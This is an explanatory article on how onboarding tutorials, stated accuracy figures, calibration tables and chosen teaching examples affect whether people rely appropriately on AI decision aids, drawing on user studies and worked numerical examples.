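# Onboarding Tutorials and Calibration Training for Users of AI Decision Aids

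## What does a person need to know before using an AI decision aid?

An AI decision aid gives a prediction or recommendation to a person who makes the final decision. For example, a doctor screening for breast cancer may see the aid's assessment next to the scan, and a loan officer may see its prediction of whether an applicant will repay. Onboarding teaches the person about a particular aid before they use it for real decisions. It can be one sentence stating how accurate the aid is, or a session of practice cases with answers. Its purpose is to help the person use the aid's good advice and notice when its advice is wrong.

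*Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars* (Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag, 2021) gives practical reasons for leaving the decision with a person. Legal and accountability rules may prohibit a machine from making the final call when the stakes are high, and the person may have information the AI lacks, such as something a patient mentioned in passing. But this arrangement works well only if the person can tell when to rely on the AI.

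People often can't learn on the job how far to trust an aid, because nobody tells them who was right. A loan officer never finds out whether the applicants she turned down would have repaid. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested how much such feedback matters. Participants answered reasoning questions, discussed five of them with a language model, and then answered those five again. The model always argued for the correct answer with some participants and always for the wrong one with others. When participants saw the correct answer after each conversation, they went along with the helpful model 67% of the time and the unhelpful one 21%. Without that feedback the figures were 38% and 48%, and the researchers found no advantage for the helpful model. Five conversations is a short trial, but an adviser that is always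 wrong should be the easiest kind to spot, and an aid that errs once in five cases is presumably harder.

Lu and Yin (2021), in *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*, found that people who lack feedback on a model's performance judge it partly by how often it agrees with them. Agreement is a poor guide to accuracy because a person who is wrong will underrate an aid that is right and overrate one that makes the same mistake.

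### Reliance, trust and mental models

Reliance means following the AI's advice in a decision, which is a behavior an observer can record. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, contrast it with trust, which is an attitude. A customer may distrust a bank adviser and still conclude that following the advice is the best option available. Overreliance is following the AI when it is wrong, and underreliance is rejecting it when it is right. Appropriate reliance is following the AI when it is right and overruling it when it is wrong. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, trace the concern about overreliance and underreliance to Parasuraman and Riley's 1997 typology, which included the "misuse" and "disuse" of automation.

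A person's mental model of an AI, meaning their beliefs about when it is right or wrong, guides their reliance on it. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal et al., 2019) gives the simplest formal version, a function that labels every possible input by whether the person trusts the AI to get it right. Real mental models are less complete because people build them from limited contact with the system.

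Many aids attach a confidence score to each prediction, which estimates how likely the prediction is to be correct. Model calibration is how closely those scores match the AI's actual accuracy at each score. If the AI is well calibrated, about 80% of the predictions it scores at 80% are correct. User calibration is how closely a person's beliefs about the AI's accuracy match its actual accuracy. A user can be badly calibrated even when the model is well calibrated, for instance if they dismiss every score as marketing.

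### Overall accuracy, accuracy by score, accuracy by region

It matters a lot whether a user learns the AI's overall accuracy, its accuracy at each confidence score, or its accuracy in each region. A region is a group of similar cases on which the AI, or the person, is notably more or less accurate than on other cases.

Suppose an AI aid reads X-rays, half from adults and half from children. It is right on 95% of the adult images and 60% of the children's. A doctor working alone is right on 75% of each.

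| What the doctor does | Adults | Children | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never follows the AI | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Always follows the AI | 95% | 60% | 77.5% |
| Follows it on adults only | 95% | 75% | 85% |

A doctor who is 75% accurate and knows only that the AI is 77.5% accurate overall should follow it every time, which gains her 2.5 points. If she also knew the AI's accuracy in each region, she would gain 10 points instead.

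Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) name these quantities in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*. Their baseline is the better score of always using the AI and always using the person, here 77.5%. Their benchmark is the score of an ideal decision-maker who chooses between the two case by case, here 85% if the patient's age is the only information available. Knowing when to rely on the AI can therefore add at most 7.5 points.

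They also distinguish relying on the AI too much or too little from failing to tell cases apart, and the X-ray example shows why. Suppose each image has only two possible readings, and the doctor's errors are independent of the AI's within each age group. The ideal doctor then sides with the AI in about 38% of their disagreements, those over adults. A doctor who sided with it in the same share of disagreements, but chose them at random, would rely on it the right amount and still score only about 76%, which is worse than following it blindly.

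Good confidence scores could serve the same purpose as knowing the regions. If the aid attached scores near 95 to adult images and near 60 to children's, a doctor who knew the scores were sound could follow the aid when its score was high, ignore it when the score was low, and reach 85% without knowing that it was worse on children's images. If it attached 77.5 to every image, the scores would be perfectly calibrated over the whole set but wouldn't help her choose which predictions to follow. If it attached 95 to the children's images too, the scores would mislead her, and she would have to learn about the region some other way. The aid's overall accuracy and its confidence in a single prediction are therefore different pieces of information, and *When Confidence Meets Accuracy*, by Rechkemmer and Yin, studies what happens when people see both at once.

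Another weakness of overall accuracy is that it depends on the mix of cases. If the same aid is used in a children's hospital, its accuracy falls to 60%, even though the aid hasn't changed. In *Debugging as an Intervention to Facilitate Appropriate Reliance on AI Systems*, He, Bharos and Gadiraju make the related point that an accuracy figure from one dataset becomes unreliable when the AI is used on data unlike it. Regional figures still hold when the mix changes, but not when an untested kind of case appears.

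Users may not notice the regions on their own. In *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023), participants expected an AI's different abilities to be correlated, even after seeing evidence that they were not, and their mental models largely missed its strengths and weaknesses. A doctor who made the same assumption would see the aid do well on adults and expect it to do well on children.

### Why the person's own accuracy matters as much

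So far the doctor has been equally good at both kinds of image. In the next case, she is better at one kind than the other, but her average is still 75% and the AI is unchanged.

If she is right on 60% of adults and 90% of children, she is strong where the AI is weak, and following it only on adults now gives 92.5% accuracy overall. If she is right on 90% of adults and 60% of children, she and the AI are both weaker on children, and the best she can do is 77.5%, the same as following the AI blindly. The AI's strong and weak regions are the same in both cases, but teaching them to her can raise her accuracy 15 points above blind following in the first case and not at all in the second.

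In their account of onboarding, Mozannar and colleagues compare the person's expected error with the AI's on each case, and the person should learn to use the AI's answer when their own expected error is at least as large. Telling someone that "the AI is only 60% accurate on children" is therefore not enough, because they also need to know how accurate they would be themselves. Someone who would do no better than a coin flip on those images has reason to follow the AI.

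In *Appropriate reliance on GenAI*, Passi, Dhanorkar and Vorvoreanu list overestimating one's own performance among the causes of underreliance and underestimating it among the causes of overreliance. They also cite Fok and Weld's distinction between judging reliance by its outcome and judging it by its strategy. The doctor who follows the AI on every adult image is using the best strategy available to her, but the AI is wrong on 5% of those images, and a researcher judging by outcome will count those cases as overreliance. Training could not remove these errors unless it gave her another way to identify them, so an overreliance rate above zero does not by itself show that the user acted unreasonably.

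### Measuring what onboarding achieves

The simplest outcome measure is the agreement rate, the share of decisions in which the person's final answer matches the AI's. However, a person and an AI that are both usually right will usually agree, even if the AI has no influence. Researchers therefore often ask for a first answer, show the advice, and then ask for a final answer. This lets them measure the switch rate, which is how often the person moves to the AI's answer when the two initially differ. In *Not All Trust is the Same* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2026), about 300 people judged whether students would graduate or drop out. Their final answers matched the AI's 73% of the time, but those who gave a first answer switched in only 35% of disagreements. Asking for a first answer may also change the behaviour being studied, since it raised overreliance in this experiment.

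Neither rate accounts for whether the advice was correct. Researchers therefore compute an overreliance rate, which is the share of the AI's wrong advice that the person followed, and an underreliance rate, which is the share of its correct advice that the person rejected. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies, of which 13 reported overreliance and only 8 reported underreliance.

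Schemmer and colleagues object that even these rates mix up influence and coincidence. If the person would have made the same mistake unaided, the AI did not lead them into it. Their measure, "appropriateness of reliance", therefore sets aside every case in which the first answer and the advice agree, and consists of two fractions:

- Relative AI reliance: of the cases where the person was first wrong and the AI right, the share in which the person switched to the correct answer.
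- Relative self-reliance: of the cases where the person was first right and the AI wrong, the share in which the person kept the correct answer.

AI reliance and self-reliance both run from 0 to 1, and a perfect user scores 1 on each. In the same work, people who used plain AI advice to judge whether hotel reviews were fake scored about 0.30 on AI reliance and 0.72 on self-reliance. They were fairly good at resisting bad advice but poor at accepting the good advice they needed, a difference that a single agreement rate would not show.

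Many studies also ask people how much they trust the aid. For example, Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach recorded both self-reported trust and how often people revised their predictions to match the model's in *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*. But Spillner and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.25 between reported trust and agreement, so one accounts for about 6% of the variation in the other. A tutorial may therefore change how much trust people report without changing their decisions much.

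Last comes team accuracy, the share of correct final decisions made by a person with the AI's help. It is the measure that matters most to a patient or a loan applicant, and it can stand still while the others move. Take 100 yes-or-no cases in which the AI is right on 80 and wrong on 20:

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Follows correct advice (80 cases) | 72 | 64 |
| Overrules wrong advice (20 cases) | 4 | 12 |
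| Overreliance rate | 80% | 40% |
| Underreliance rate | 10% | 20% |
| Team accuracy | 76% | 76% |

Training has halved overreliance without making the person more accurate. She has become more suspicious of all the AI's advice, so she loses eight correct answers and gains eight. Because correct advice is four times as common as wrong advice, a 10-point rise in underreliance cancels a 40-point fall in overreliance. With an AI that is right 95% of the time, a rise of about 2 points would cancel the same fall. Researchers who reported only overreliance would still call the training a success.

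The mix of test cases can also make such training look more effective than it is. Experimenters often include extra AI errors to have enough to study, and in the hotel-review experiment half the advice was wrong by design. On a test like that, training would raise the accuracy of the person in the table from 55% to 70%, even though the same habits gain her nothing at the aid's real error rate.

All of this assumes that an answer is either right or wrong. Ibrahim and colleagues argue that this assumption often fails for language models, because their output can be partly correct and influences the user gradually over a conversation, with no single moment when the user accepts it. The measures still work for a language model that answers questions with known answers, but they are much less informative about one that helps draft a report.

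### Kinds of onboarding

The simplest onboarding tells the person the aid's overall accuracy. A calibration table breaks that figure down by confidence score. In example-based teaching, the person works through a few selected cases and sees after each one how they and the AI did. *Improving Human-AI Collaboration With Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023) uses the term "behaviour descriptions" for statements of how the AI performs on particular subgroups of cases. Rule-based teaching uses an algorithm to search past cases for regions where the person should or should not follow the AI, then describes each region in words. For language models, a teacher can describe failure patterns, which are the kinds of question the model often gets wrong, and then check whether users can predict its errors. Error-exposure training has people practise on cases where the aid gives bad advice. Training about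 the user's own ability gives people feedback on their unaided answers so that they can compare their ability with the AI's.

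## Does telling people how accurate the AI is change how they use it?

The simplest onboarding is a sentence giving the aid's accuracy. This changes how often people follow the aid, but mostly before they have seen how well it performs. Yin and colleagues showed this with 1,994 people recruited on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. For each of 40 real speed dates, participants read about the date and predicted whether one of the two people would want to see the other again, then saw a model's prediction and could change their answer.

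Some participants read nothing about the model's accuracy. The others read that its predictions were correct for 60%, 70%, 90% or 95% of the speed daters in a large earlier test. All four figures were true because the researchers had built four models. They chose 40 dates on which all four models made the same predictions, so any difference between the groups came from the stated figure. After 20 dates, all participants saw their own score and the model's, which was 80% in every group.

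Before that screen, people who had read that the model was 90% or 95% accurate followed it more often than people who had read 60%, 70% or no figure. There were almost no significant differences within either group, so people who had read 60% followed the model about as often as people who had read no figure. The stated accuracy accounted for about 6% of the variation in switch rates before the screen and 1.4% after it. A bonus of 10 cents per correct answer had no detectable effect.

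In a second experiment, 757 people were told that the model was 60% or 90% accurate and were then shown that it had scored 100% or 55%. After a perfect score, those told 90% still followed the model more than those told 60%. After a score of 55%, the difference disappeared. A third experiment, with 1,042 people, widened the gap in stated accuracy to 50% versus 90%, and the stated figure still made a difference after a score of 55%. Seeing the model's score therefore weakens the effect of stated accuracy but doesn't always remove it.

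People who had read that the model was 95% accurate and then saw it score 80% followed it slightly more afterward, as did every other group in the first experiment. The best-fitting explanation was that people compared the model's score with their own, and only 3.4% of them had done at least as well as the model. But when the model scored 55% after a stated accuracy of 90%, even people who had scored below 55% did not clearly follow it more.

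It isn't clear that people should give experience so much weight. The screen covered only 20 predictions, and a model that gets 16 of 20 right could plausibly have a true accuracy anywhere from about 58% to 92%. The stated figures came from 500 test cases each, so their margins of error are only 2 to 4 points. The stated figure is a much better guide if the new cases resemble the test cases, but if they don't, 20 new cases may be more informative than 500 old ones. Users can't tell which applies from a percentage alone, and Yin and colleagues suggest describing the test data alongside it.

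### When the figure is wrong, or people don't believe it

In *The Effect of Incorrect Reliability Information on Expectations, Perceptions, and Use*, Barg-Walkow and Rogers told participants that an automated aid was 60%, 75% or 90% reliable, when it was 75% reliable for everyone. They ran two experiments, one lasting two days and the other four. At the start, participants believed the figure they were given. After the first day, the beliefs of the group told 90% no longer differed from the aid's true reliability, but the group told 60% underrated the aid until the end of both experiments.

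Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) report in *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* that even the people who heard the true figure underestimated the aid. They connect such underestimates with an expectation that automation will be perfect, which makes people give each error too much weight. Because people notice errors, that would explain why the effect of too high a figure fades quickly while the effect of too low a figure does not. The paper also describes a simulated X-ray task in which Pop and colleagues found that people with high expectations of an aid were more sensitive to changes in its reliability.

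Barg-Walkow and Rogers found few differences in how much the groups used the aid, so the 90% group benefited little from its more accurate beliefs. The case for exaggerating an aid's accuracy is therefore weak, and a designer who exaggerated would also lose credibility once users noticed.

Timing may explain why the small effect on use differs from the speed-dating result. Yin and colleagues found their largest effect before people had any feedback, while Barg-Walkow and Rogers's participants worked with the aid for days. More accurate beliefs also may not improve performance. Zhang and colleagues cite an experiment by Merritt and colleagues, who found no evidence that people who adjusted their beliefs to an aid's changing reliability did the task better or caught more of the aid's failures.

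People may also discount a true figure from the start. Kocielnik, Amershi and Bennett (2019), in *Will You Accept an Imperfect AI?*, studied an email assistant that highlights requests for meetings. Early tests suggested that people expected such a tool to be right about 75% of the time, so the researchers set its accuracy at 50% to make sure it would disappoint. Participants who saw a gauge showing 50%, with a sentence explaining it, still expected the assistant to be right about 68% of the time, compared with about 79% for people who had seen other introductory material. Stating the true accuracy therefore removed less than half of the overestimate.

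In a second study, 400 people handled 20 emails with the assistant. The researchers tested the gauge, a set of worked examples and a slider for adjusting how readily the assistant highlighted a sentence. These made people more satisfied with the assistant and more willing to use it, but only with a version that rarely highlighted a sentence by mistake. Being willing to use a tool that is wrong half the time doesn't mean that people knew which highlights to ignore.

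### Which accuracy figure to give

A single aid has several accuracy figures, and some are much easier to act on than others. Du, Huang and Yang (2019), in *Not all information is equal*, give the example of an airport scanner that raises an alarm for 95% of threats and stays silent for 95% of harmless bags. If 1% of bags contain a threat, then 100 out of 10,000 bags do, and 95 of those set off the alarm. Of the 9,900 harmless bags, 495 also set it off. Only 95 of the 590 alarms (16%) are therefore correct.

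The officer needs the 16%, because she sees the alarm and has to decide what to do about it. To use the 95% directly, she would already have to know whether the bag contains a threat, which is what she is trying to find out. Yet doctors usually get figures like the 95% for a new test, called its sensitivity and specificity. Converting the 95% to the 16% requires knowing how common threats are and doing the calculation above, which most people find hard.

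Du and colleagues tested the difference on 60 students, who steered a simulated swarm of drones while watching its photographs for any person, who counted as a threat. A detector helped by sounding an alarm. Students could see either the steering display or the photographs but not both, so checking the detector cost them points on steering. Each group learned one kind of accuracy figure, and every student had to calculate an example correctly before starting. The figure then stayed on the screen. These are the results for the less reliable of two detectors:

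| What the group learned | Figures given | Silent trials left unchecked |
|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 74% | 47% |
| Accuracy of each output | Right in 54% of alarms and 92% of silences | 84% |
| Accuracy on each kind of scene | Right on 87% of threats and 69% of safe scenes | 38% |

Students who were told that the detector's silence was right 92% of the time mostly didn't check the silent trials. Those told only its overall accuracy checked more than half of them, though the detector was the same. Despite the extra checking, all three groups detected threats about equally well. The group told the accuracy for each kind of scene had the lowest combined score on the two tasks, but students told the accuracy of each output didn't score significantly higher than those told only the overall figure. Every group received some figure, so the experiment can't show whether giving any of these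 figures is better than giving none.

Du and colleagues treat 92% as the ideal share of silent trials to leave unchecked, which is questionable. A student who can't tell which silences are wrong can't pick the right 8% to check. She should check all of them or none, depending on how bad a missed threat is compared with the lost steering time. The students needed to learn from the figure that a silence was much more dependable than an alarm.

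### How to make a calibration table

A calibration table extends the same idea to confidence scores. A score is useful only if the user knows how often predictions with that score are right. Nizri, Azaria and colleagues (2025) note in *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* that modern neural networks tend to be overconfident. For example, a weather model might give a 90% chance of rain on days when it rains only 70% of the time.

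To make the table, a developer runs the aid on cases that have known answers and that played no part in its training. The developer then groups the predictions by confidence score, counts the correct ones in each group and divides by the size of the group. A reliability diagram is the same information as a graph, with the score along one axis and the share correct along the other. Here is a small invented example:

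| Confidence score | Predictions | Correct | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 50 | 39 | 78% |
| 70% | 100 | 55 | 55% |

Suppose the user is right 65% of the time without help, on both groups of cases. Both scores are higher than 65%, so if she believed them she would follow the aid every time and be right on 94 of the 150 cases, or 63%, which is worse than working alone. With the table, she would follow only the predictions scored at 90%. She could expect 39 correct answers from those and 65 from her own judgment on the other 100 cases, or 69% overall. If she knew only that the aid's overall accuracy was 63%, she would ignore it and stay at 65%.

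The percentages in the table are less reliable when they are based on few cases. With 50 cases in a band, the 78% has a margin of error of about 11 points, so the true figure could plausibly be as low as 67%. That is still just above the user's 65%, but her accuracy is an estimate too. If it also came from 50 cases, its margin would be about 13 points, and the evidence that the aid is more accurate than she is in that band would be weak. Reducing the margin on the 78% to 5 points would take about 260 cases. A developer can get more cases per band by making the bands wider, but then each band mixes predictions that users should treat differently.

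The table also needs a column for the user's own accuracy in each confidence band, because cases where the aid has low confidence may be hard for people too. Such tables usually omit this column.

Developers can instead correct the scores themselves, so that users have nothing to look up. Nizri and colleagues tested this with 150 people in five groups, who each saw 20 rain forecasts and rated how likely they were to cancel an outdoor activity. The correction cut the average gap between the scores and the actual frequencies from about 9 points to less than 1, but this alone was not enough to bring people's decisions closer to the forecasts. The researchers had to add a second adjustment based on prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's account of how people weigh gains, losses and probabilities. Under that theory, people treat high probabilities as lower than they are, so the adjusted system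 displayed a higher number to compensate. Decisions then tracked the forecasts more closely, both in this test and in a second one on loans, though people reported no more trust in the model.

If prospect theory is right, users may also misjudge the figures in a calibration table. On the curve that Nizri and colleagues used, a printed 78% would feel like about 66%. Adjusting the displayed number to compensate would make it deliberately wrong, and anyone who compared it with the outcomes would find the aid overconfident again. Decisions that follow a forecast more closely also aren't always better, because the right choice depends partly on how bad each outcome would be, such as rain at a picnic.

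None of these experiments gave people a calibration table or reliability diagram before they used the AI. The closest equivalent was telling one group of students how often the threat detector was right when it sounded an alarm and when it stayed silent, which amounts to a table with two rows. Their behaviour suggests that people can use accuracy figures tied to what they see on the screen, but it doesn't show that they could remember and apply a table with five or ten bands.

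People may pay little attention to confidence scores on their own. Rechkemmer and Yin tested stated accuracy, observed accuracy and confidence scores together. According to Nizri and colleagues' summary, the confidence scores had minimal impact on trust, and the two kinds of accuracy had more. A table linking the scores to a record of results might make them more persuasive, but that would need testing.

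### What an average hides

Two aids with the same accuracy can make different mistakes. Kocielnik and colleagues built two versions of their email assistant, both wrong on 10 of 20 emails. The first made eight false highlights and missed two meeting requests, while the second made two false highlights and missed eight requests. People who used the first version estimated its accuracy at about 71%, compared with about 58% for those who used the second. People were also more willing to use the first version.

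The researchers had predicted the opposite, in line with designers' common belief that false alarms annoy people most. They think the effort of fixing each error explains the result, since a user can ignore a false highlight but has to enter a missed meeting in the calendar by hand. The same 50% gauge was correct for both versions but did not show this difference. The difference would matter far more in medicine, where an accuracy figure counts an unnecessary second look at a scan and a missed tumour as one error each.

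An average also hides differences between regions, as in the X-ray example. The "human-AI card" is meant to give users both the average and the breakdown. In *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023) designed it to cover the minimum that people should know before working with an AI. It lists the AI's inputs and outputs, the source of its training data and what its developers trained it to do. It then gives the average accuracy of the AI and of people, followed by figures for subgroups.

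They filled in one card for an AI that looks for traffic lights in blurred photographs of roads. Its average accuracy was 78%, against 72% for people. The subgroup figures were:

| Kind of image | AI accuracy |
|---|---|
| More than 5 traffic lights | 90% |
| 1 to 4 traffic lights | 62% |
| No traffic lights | 86% |
| No cars | 83% |
| Few pedestrians | 76% |
| Daytime or overcast weather | 75% |

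The card doesn't give a user good reason to overrule the AI on images with one to four lights, even though its 62% accuracy there is well below the human average. The card gives human accuracy only as an average, and a small number of blurred lights may be just as hard for people to spot. She also can't tell that an image belongs to this group until she has decided whether it contains a light, which is the question she wanted help with. The first three rows, like the airport scanner's 95%, give accuracy for cases grouped by the correct answer, which the user doesn't yet know.

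Suppose 10% of the images have more than five lights, 35% have one to four and 55% have none, a mix that gives exactly the 78% average. The AI is then right about 80% of the time when it reports a light and about 77% of the time when it reports none. Both figures are above the human average of 72%, so a user of average ability who can't sort the images any further should follow the AI whatever it reports, despite the 62% figure. She can see for herself whether the last three rows apply, since they describe things like the weather, but the AI's accuracy is above the human average in those rows too, so they give her no reason to overrule it.

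The human average on the card can also mislead. In Mozannar and colleagues' experiment, the people who later did the task without AI help were right 78.5% of the time, so the AI had almost none of the six-point advantage over them that was printed on the card. Having users complete a few dozen cases first and printing their own score on the card would avoid this, although a score based on so few cases would have a wide margin of error.

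The card resembles the "model card", a standard summary of a model and its performance that Mitchell and colleagues proposed in 2019. *Misplaced Trust* (2020) noted that no experiment had conclusively shown whether such information helps users, or which users it helps. The traffic-light experiment doesn't settle the question, because Mozannar and colleagues gave the card to every participant, including those who received no further onboarding.

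## Can a few chosen examples teach people where the AI fails?

People can learn to predict an AI's mistakes from examples, but there is little evidence that a few well-chosen examples help them make better decisions. With examples, unlike with an accuracy figure or a card, people have to work out for themselves what to watch for.

*Do Explanations make VQA Models more Predictable to a Human?* (Chandrasekaran, Prabhu and colleagues, 2018) studied a model with predictable quirks that answers questions about photographs. It might give the main colour of the whole picture when asked about one small object, and it usually answered "no" to "Is it raining?" whatever the picture showed. The researchers picked seven common questions by hand and gave each of 280 online workers one question with 100 different images. For each image, the worker guessed whether the model would answer correctly. Some workers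 were told after each of the first 50 guesses whether they were right, and nobody got feedback on the last 50.

On those last 50 images, workers who had received no feedback correctly predicted whether the model would be right 63% of the time, compared with about 76% for workers who had received feedback. Always guessing that the model was right would have scored 58%. Other workers had to guess the model's exact answer, and feedback raised their accuracy from 21% to 51%. Part of that gain probably came from learning which answers the model gave most often, since always naming its most common answer to the question would have scored 31%.

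The researchers also showed some workers the model's confidence in its top five answers, or a map of the parts of the image that influenced the model. None of these explanations made a significant difference, with or without feedback.

Practice with answers can teach people a model's quirks. But the workers needed up to 50 images to learn about a single question, and the test used the same question. Users of a real aid face many kinds of cases and won't get 50 examples of each. The workers also never had to answer the questions themselves, so the experiment doesn't show whether predicting the model's failures would improve their own decisions.

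### Ten examples of fake reviews

In *Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?*, Lai, Liu and Tan (2020) cut the number of examples to ten and used an algorithm to choose them. The task was to spot fake hotel reviews. People do this badly, but a simple model was 86% accurate. For each example, participants judged the review and then saw the correct answer and the model's prediction, with highlights on the ten words that most influenced it. The word "Chicago" counted as evidence of a fake, for instance, because people who invent a hotel stay tend to name the city instead of specific places.

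The researchers compared two ways of choosing examples. SP-LIME picks examples that together contain as many of the model's important words as possible. The other also repeats important words after a gap, because spaced repetition helps people remember. Other groups got ten random examples, written guidelines based on research papers, or guidelines plus spaced examples, and a control group got no tutorial.

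In the first experiment, 480 people then judged 20 new reviews without help from the model. Every tutorial group scored around 60%, higher than the control group, but the difference was significant only for random examples and for guidelines. The chosen examples did no better than random ones. About 90% of those who got guidelines plus spaced examples called their tutorial useful, significantly more than in the random-example group, but they did not score significantly higher.

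Two more experiments, each with 480 new people, left some help on the screen during the test, and accuracy rose to about 70%. Everyone in the second experiment had taken a tutorial, so it can't show what the tutorial added. In the third, people with a tutorial did better than people without one, but the screen showed only highlighted words, not the model's prediction. So none of the experiments tested whether a tutorial helps people decide when to follow a prediction.

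These tutorials were also unlikely to teach people where the model fails, because the model got all ten examples right. The examples came from its training data, on which it did better than on new reviews. Anyone who took them as representative would have concluded that the model was always right. Lai and colleagues suggest that tutorials should show a model's weaknesses as well as its strengths.

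### A model of the learner

An example can contain many of the model's important words without correcting a bad decision. In a 2021 paper, Mozannar and colleagues instead chose examples by estimating how many wrong decisions each one would correct. This required predicting what a person would do after seeing an example, so they started with a mathematical model of the learner.

On each case, the learner either answers alone or defers, which means letting the AI answer. She starts with a prior habit, such as deferring whenever she is unsure. Each teaching example then gives her a lesson (defer or don't) and a sense of how similar a new case must be for the lesson to apply. When a new case arrives, she decides like this:

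- She recalls every teaching example that is similar enough to the new case.
- If there are none, she follows her prior habit.
- If there are some, they vote, and the more similar ones count for more.

Example i votes if K(z, zᵢ) > γᵢ, where K(z, zᵢ) is its similarity to the new case z and γᵢ is its similarity threshold. She defers if the examples that taught her to defer account for more than half of the total similarity among those that vote.

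This is a version of nearest-neighbour classification, a standard method that labels a new case from the most similar known cases. Mozannar and colleagues chose it because cognitive science research suggests that people make complex decisions by recalling similar experiences. They also assume the learner is already an expert in the task, so teaching changes when she defers to the AI but not how well she answers.

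In this model, learners apply a lesson only to similar questions, so seeing the AI do well on soccer questions doesn't change what they expect on film questions. Real people may generalise much further, like the participants in *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI*, who expected an AI that was good at one task to be good at others. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (2024) collected data on how people generalise from one answer by a language model to what else it can do. These generalisations were predictable but didn't match the models' abilities well. When mistakes had serious consequences, a more capable model could do worse on the questions that people chose to give it.

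The similarity measure is also a guess. Mozannar and colleagues suggest using a neural network to turn each text into a list of numbers and comparing the lists, but two passages with similar numbers may not look similar to a person.

### How the algorithm picks an example

The algorithm needs past cases with known answers that the AI was not trained on, and an estimate of how often the person gets each kind of case wrong. It builds the teaching set one example at a time. At each step, it tries every remaining case as the next example, with every possible size of region around it. It simulates how the person would then decide on all the past cases, and keeps the example and region that leave the fewest errors. Computer scientists call this a greedy search because it takes the best next step without planning ahead.

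Suppose there are 20 past questions, 12 about soccer and 8 about films. The AI is right on every soccer question and wrong on every film question. The person gets half of each kind right and never defers, so she starts with 10 errors, 6 on soccer and 4 on films. These are some of the algorithm's options:

| Example | Region | Lesson | Errors left | Errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soccer question | 4 soccer questions | Defer | 8 | 2 |
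| Soccer question | All 12 soccer questions | Defer | 4 | 6 |
| Soccer question | All 20 questions | Defer | 8 | 2 |
| Film question | All 8 film questions | Don't defer | 10 | 0 |

The algorithm picks the soccer example with the region of all 12 soccer questions. The film example removes no errors because she already answers film questions herself. No example can remove more errors after that, so she could finish the course without seeing the AI fail. This does no harm if she behaves like the model learner. But if she concludes that the AI is good in general, she will defer on films too and make 8 errors there instead of 4.

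A person who always deferred to the AI would need the opposite lesson. She would start with 8 errors, all on films. The film example would remove 4 of them, and the soccer example would remove none. The best example therefore depends on the person's habits as well as on the AI.

### What the guarantee covers

A greedy search can miss the best set, because the example that removes the most errors at one step may overlap with others that would have removed more together. But Mozannar and colleagues prove that if the best possible set of a given size would remove 100 errors, a greedy set of the same size removes at least 63. The exact minimum fraction is 1 − 1/e, where e is about 2.718.

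The proof relies on diminishing returns. An example never removes more errors late in the search than it would have removed earlier, because other examples may already have corrected some of them. Suppose the best nine examples would together remove 100 errors. At least one of them must remove at least a ninth of that total on its own, so the first greedy pick does too, leaving a gap of at most 8/9 of the 100 errors. Each later pick likewise leaves at most 8/9 of the remaining gap. After nine picks, the gap is at most (8/9)⁹ of the total, or about 35 errors. For larger sets, this share rises towards a limit of 1/e, about 37%.

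The guarantee holds only if the same action is best for every case in each region. The setting α is the minimum share of cases in a region that must have the same best action as the example, so the guarantee requires α = 1. In the table, deferring is best for only 60% of the region that covers all 20 questions, so the algorithm could not use that region at α = 1. The proof relies on new examples never making a decision worse, but when a region contains exceptions, a new example can turn a correct decision into a wrong one. The proof also assumes that the person learns exactly the region the algorithm chose.

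Mozannar and colleagues also ran simulations with learners who followed the model. Without teaching, learners who started out deferring too often fell 16.7 points short of ideal decisions. Thirty examples reduced the shortfall to 6.4 points when the algorithm had both the learners' habits and their error rates, 6.9 points when it had only the error rates, and 13.5 points when it had only the habits. The habit may matter more when there is room for only a few examples, as in the soccer case, because thirty can cover most topics whatever the habit is.

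In another simulation, which used small photographs, eight greedily chosen examples raised the learner's accuracy from 91.0% to 96.4%. Eight randomly chosen examples raised it to 95.3%, so most of the benefit came from having examples at all.

### Turning an example into a rule

A well-chosen example is useless if the person draws the wrong lesson from it. Mozannar and colleagues therefore teach each example in four stages:

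1. The person answers the question or lets the AI answer, on a screen like the one she will use later.
2. She gets feedback, which includes the correct answer, the AI's answer and whether she should have deferred.
3. She sees two contrasting cases, one just inside the region and one just outside it, for which the best actions differ. She also sees the most important words from the region, to help her work out what its cases have in common.
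4. She writes a rule that describes the region and what to do there. Her rules stay on the screen when she later uses the aid.

The researchers tested the method on 150 crowd workers, in three groups of 50, who answered questions about Wikipedia passages. To make the task harder, the researchers removed a helpful sentence from each passage. They also built a simulated AI that was always right on some of 11 topics, such as plants, films and soccer, and always wrong on the others.

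One group worked through nine examples chosen by the greedy algorithm, each from a different topic. The algorithm had no data on the workers' habits or error rates, although teaching had been much less effective in the simulations when error rates were unavailable. Another group saw 18 examples chosen with LIME, the word-highlighting method behind SP-LIME. They answered nine of these and wrote rules, but saw no contrasting cases. The last group got no teaching.

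Everyone then answered 15 questions without feedback, of which the AI got 7 right and 8 wrong. For each question, people could write an answer or press a button to let the AI answer. The taught groups couldn't see the AI's answer before pressing the button, but the untaught group could. The scores are F1 scores, which run from 0 to 100 and measure how far the words of an answer match those of the correct one:

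| | Greedy examples | LIME examples | No teaching, AI's answer visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall score | 58.2 | 52.9 | 57.6 |
| Score on questions left to the AI | 50.7 | 48.1 | 57.8 |
| Score on questions people answered | 67.6 | 56.9 | 57.6 |
| Share of questions left to the AI | 55% | 45% | 49% |

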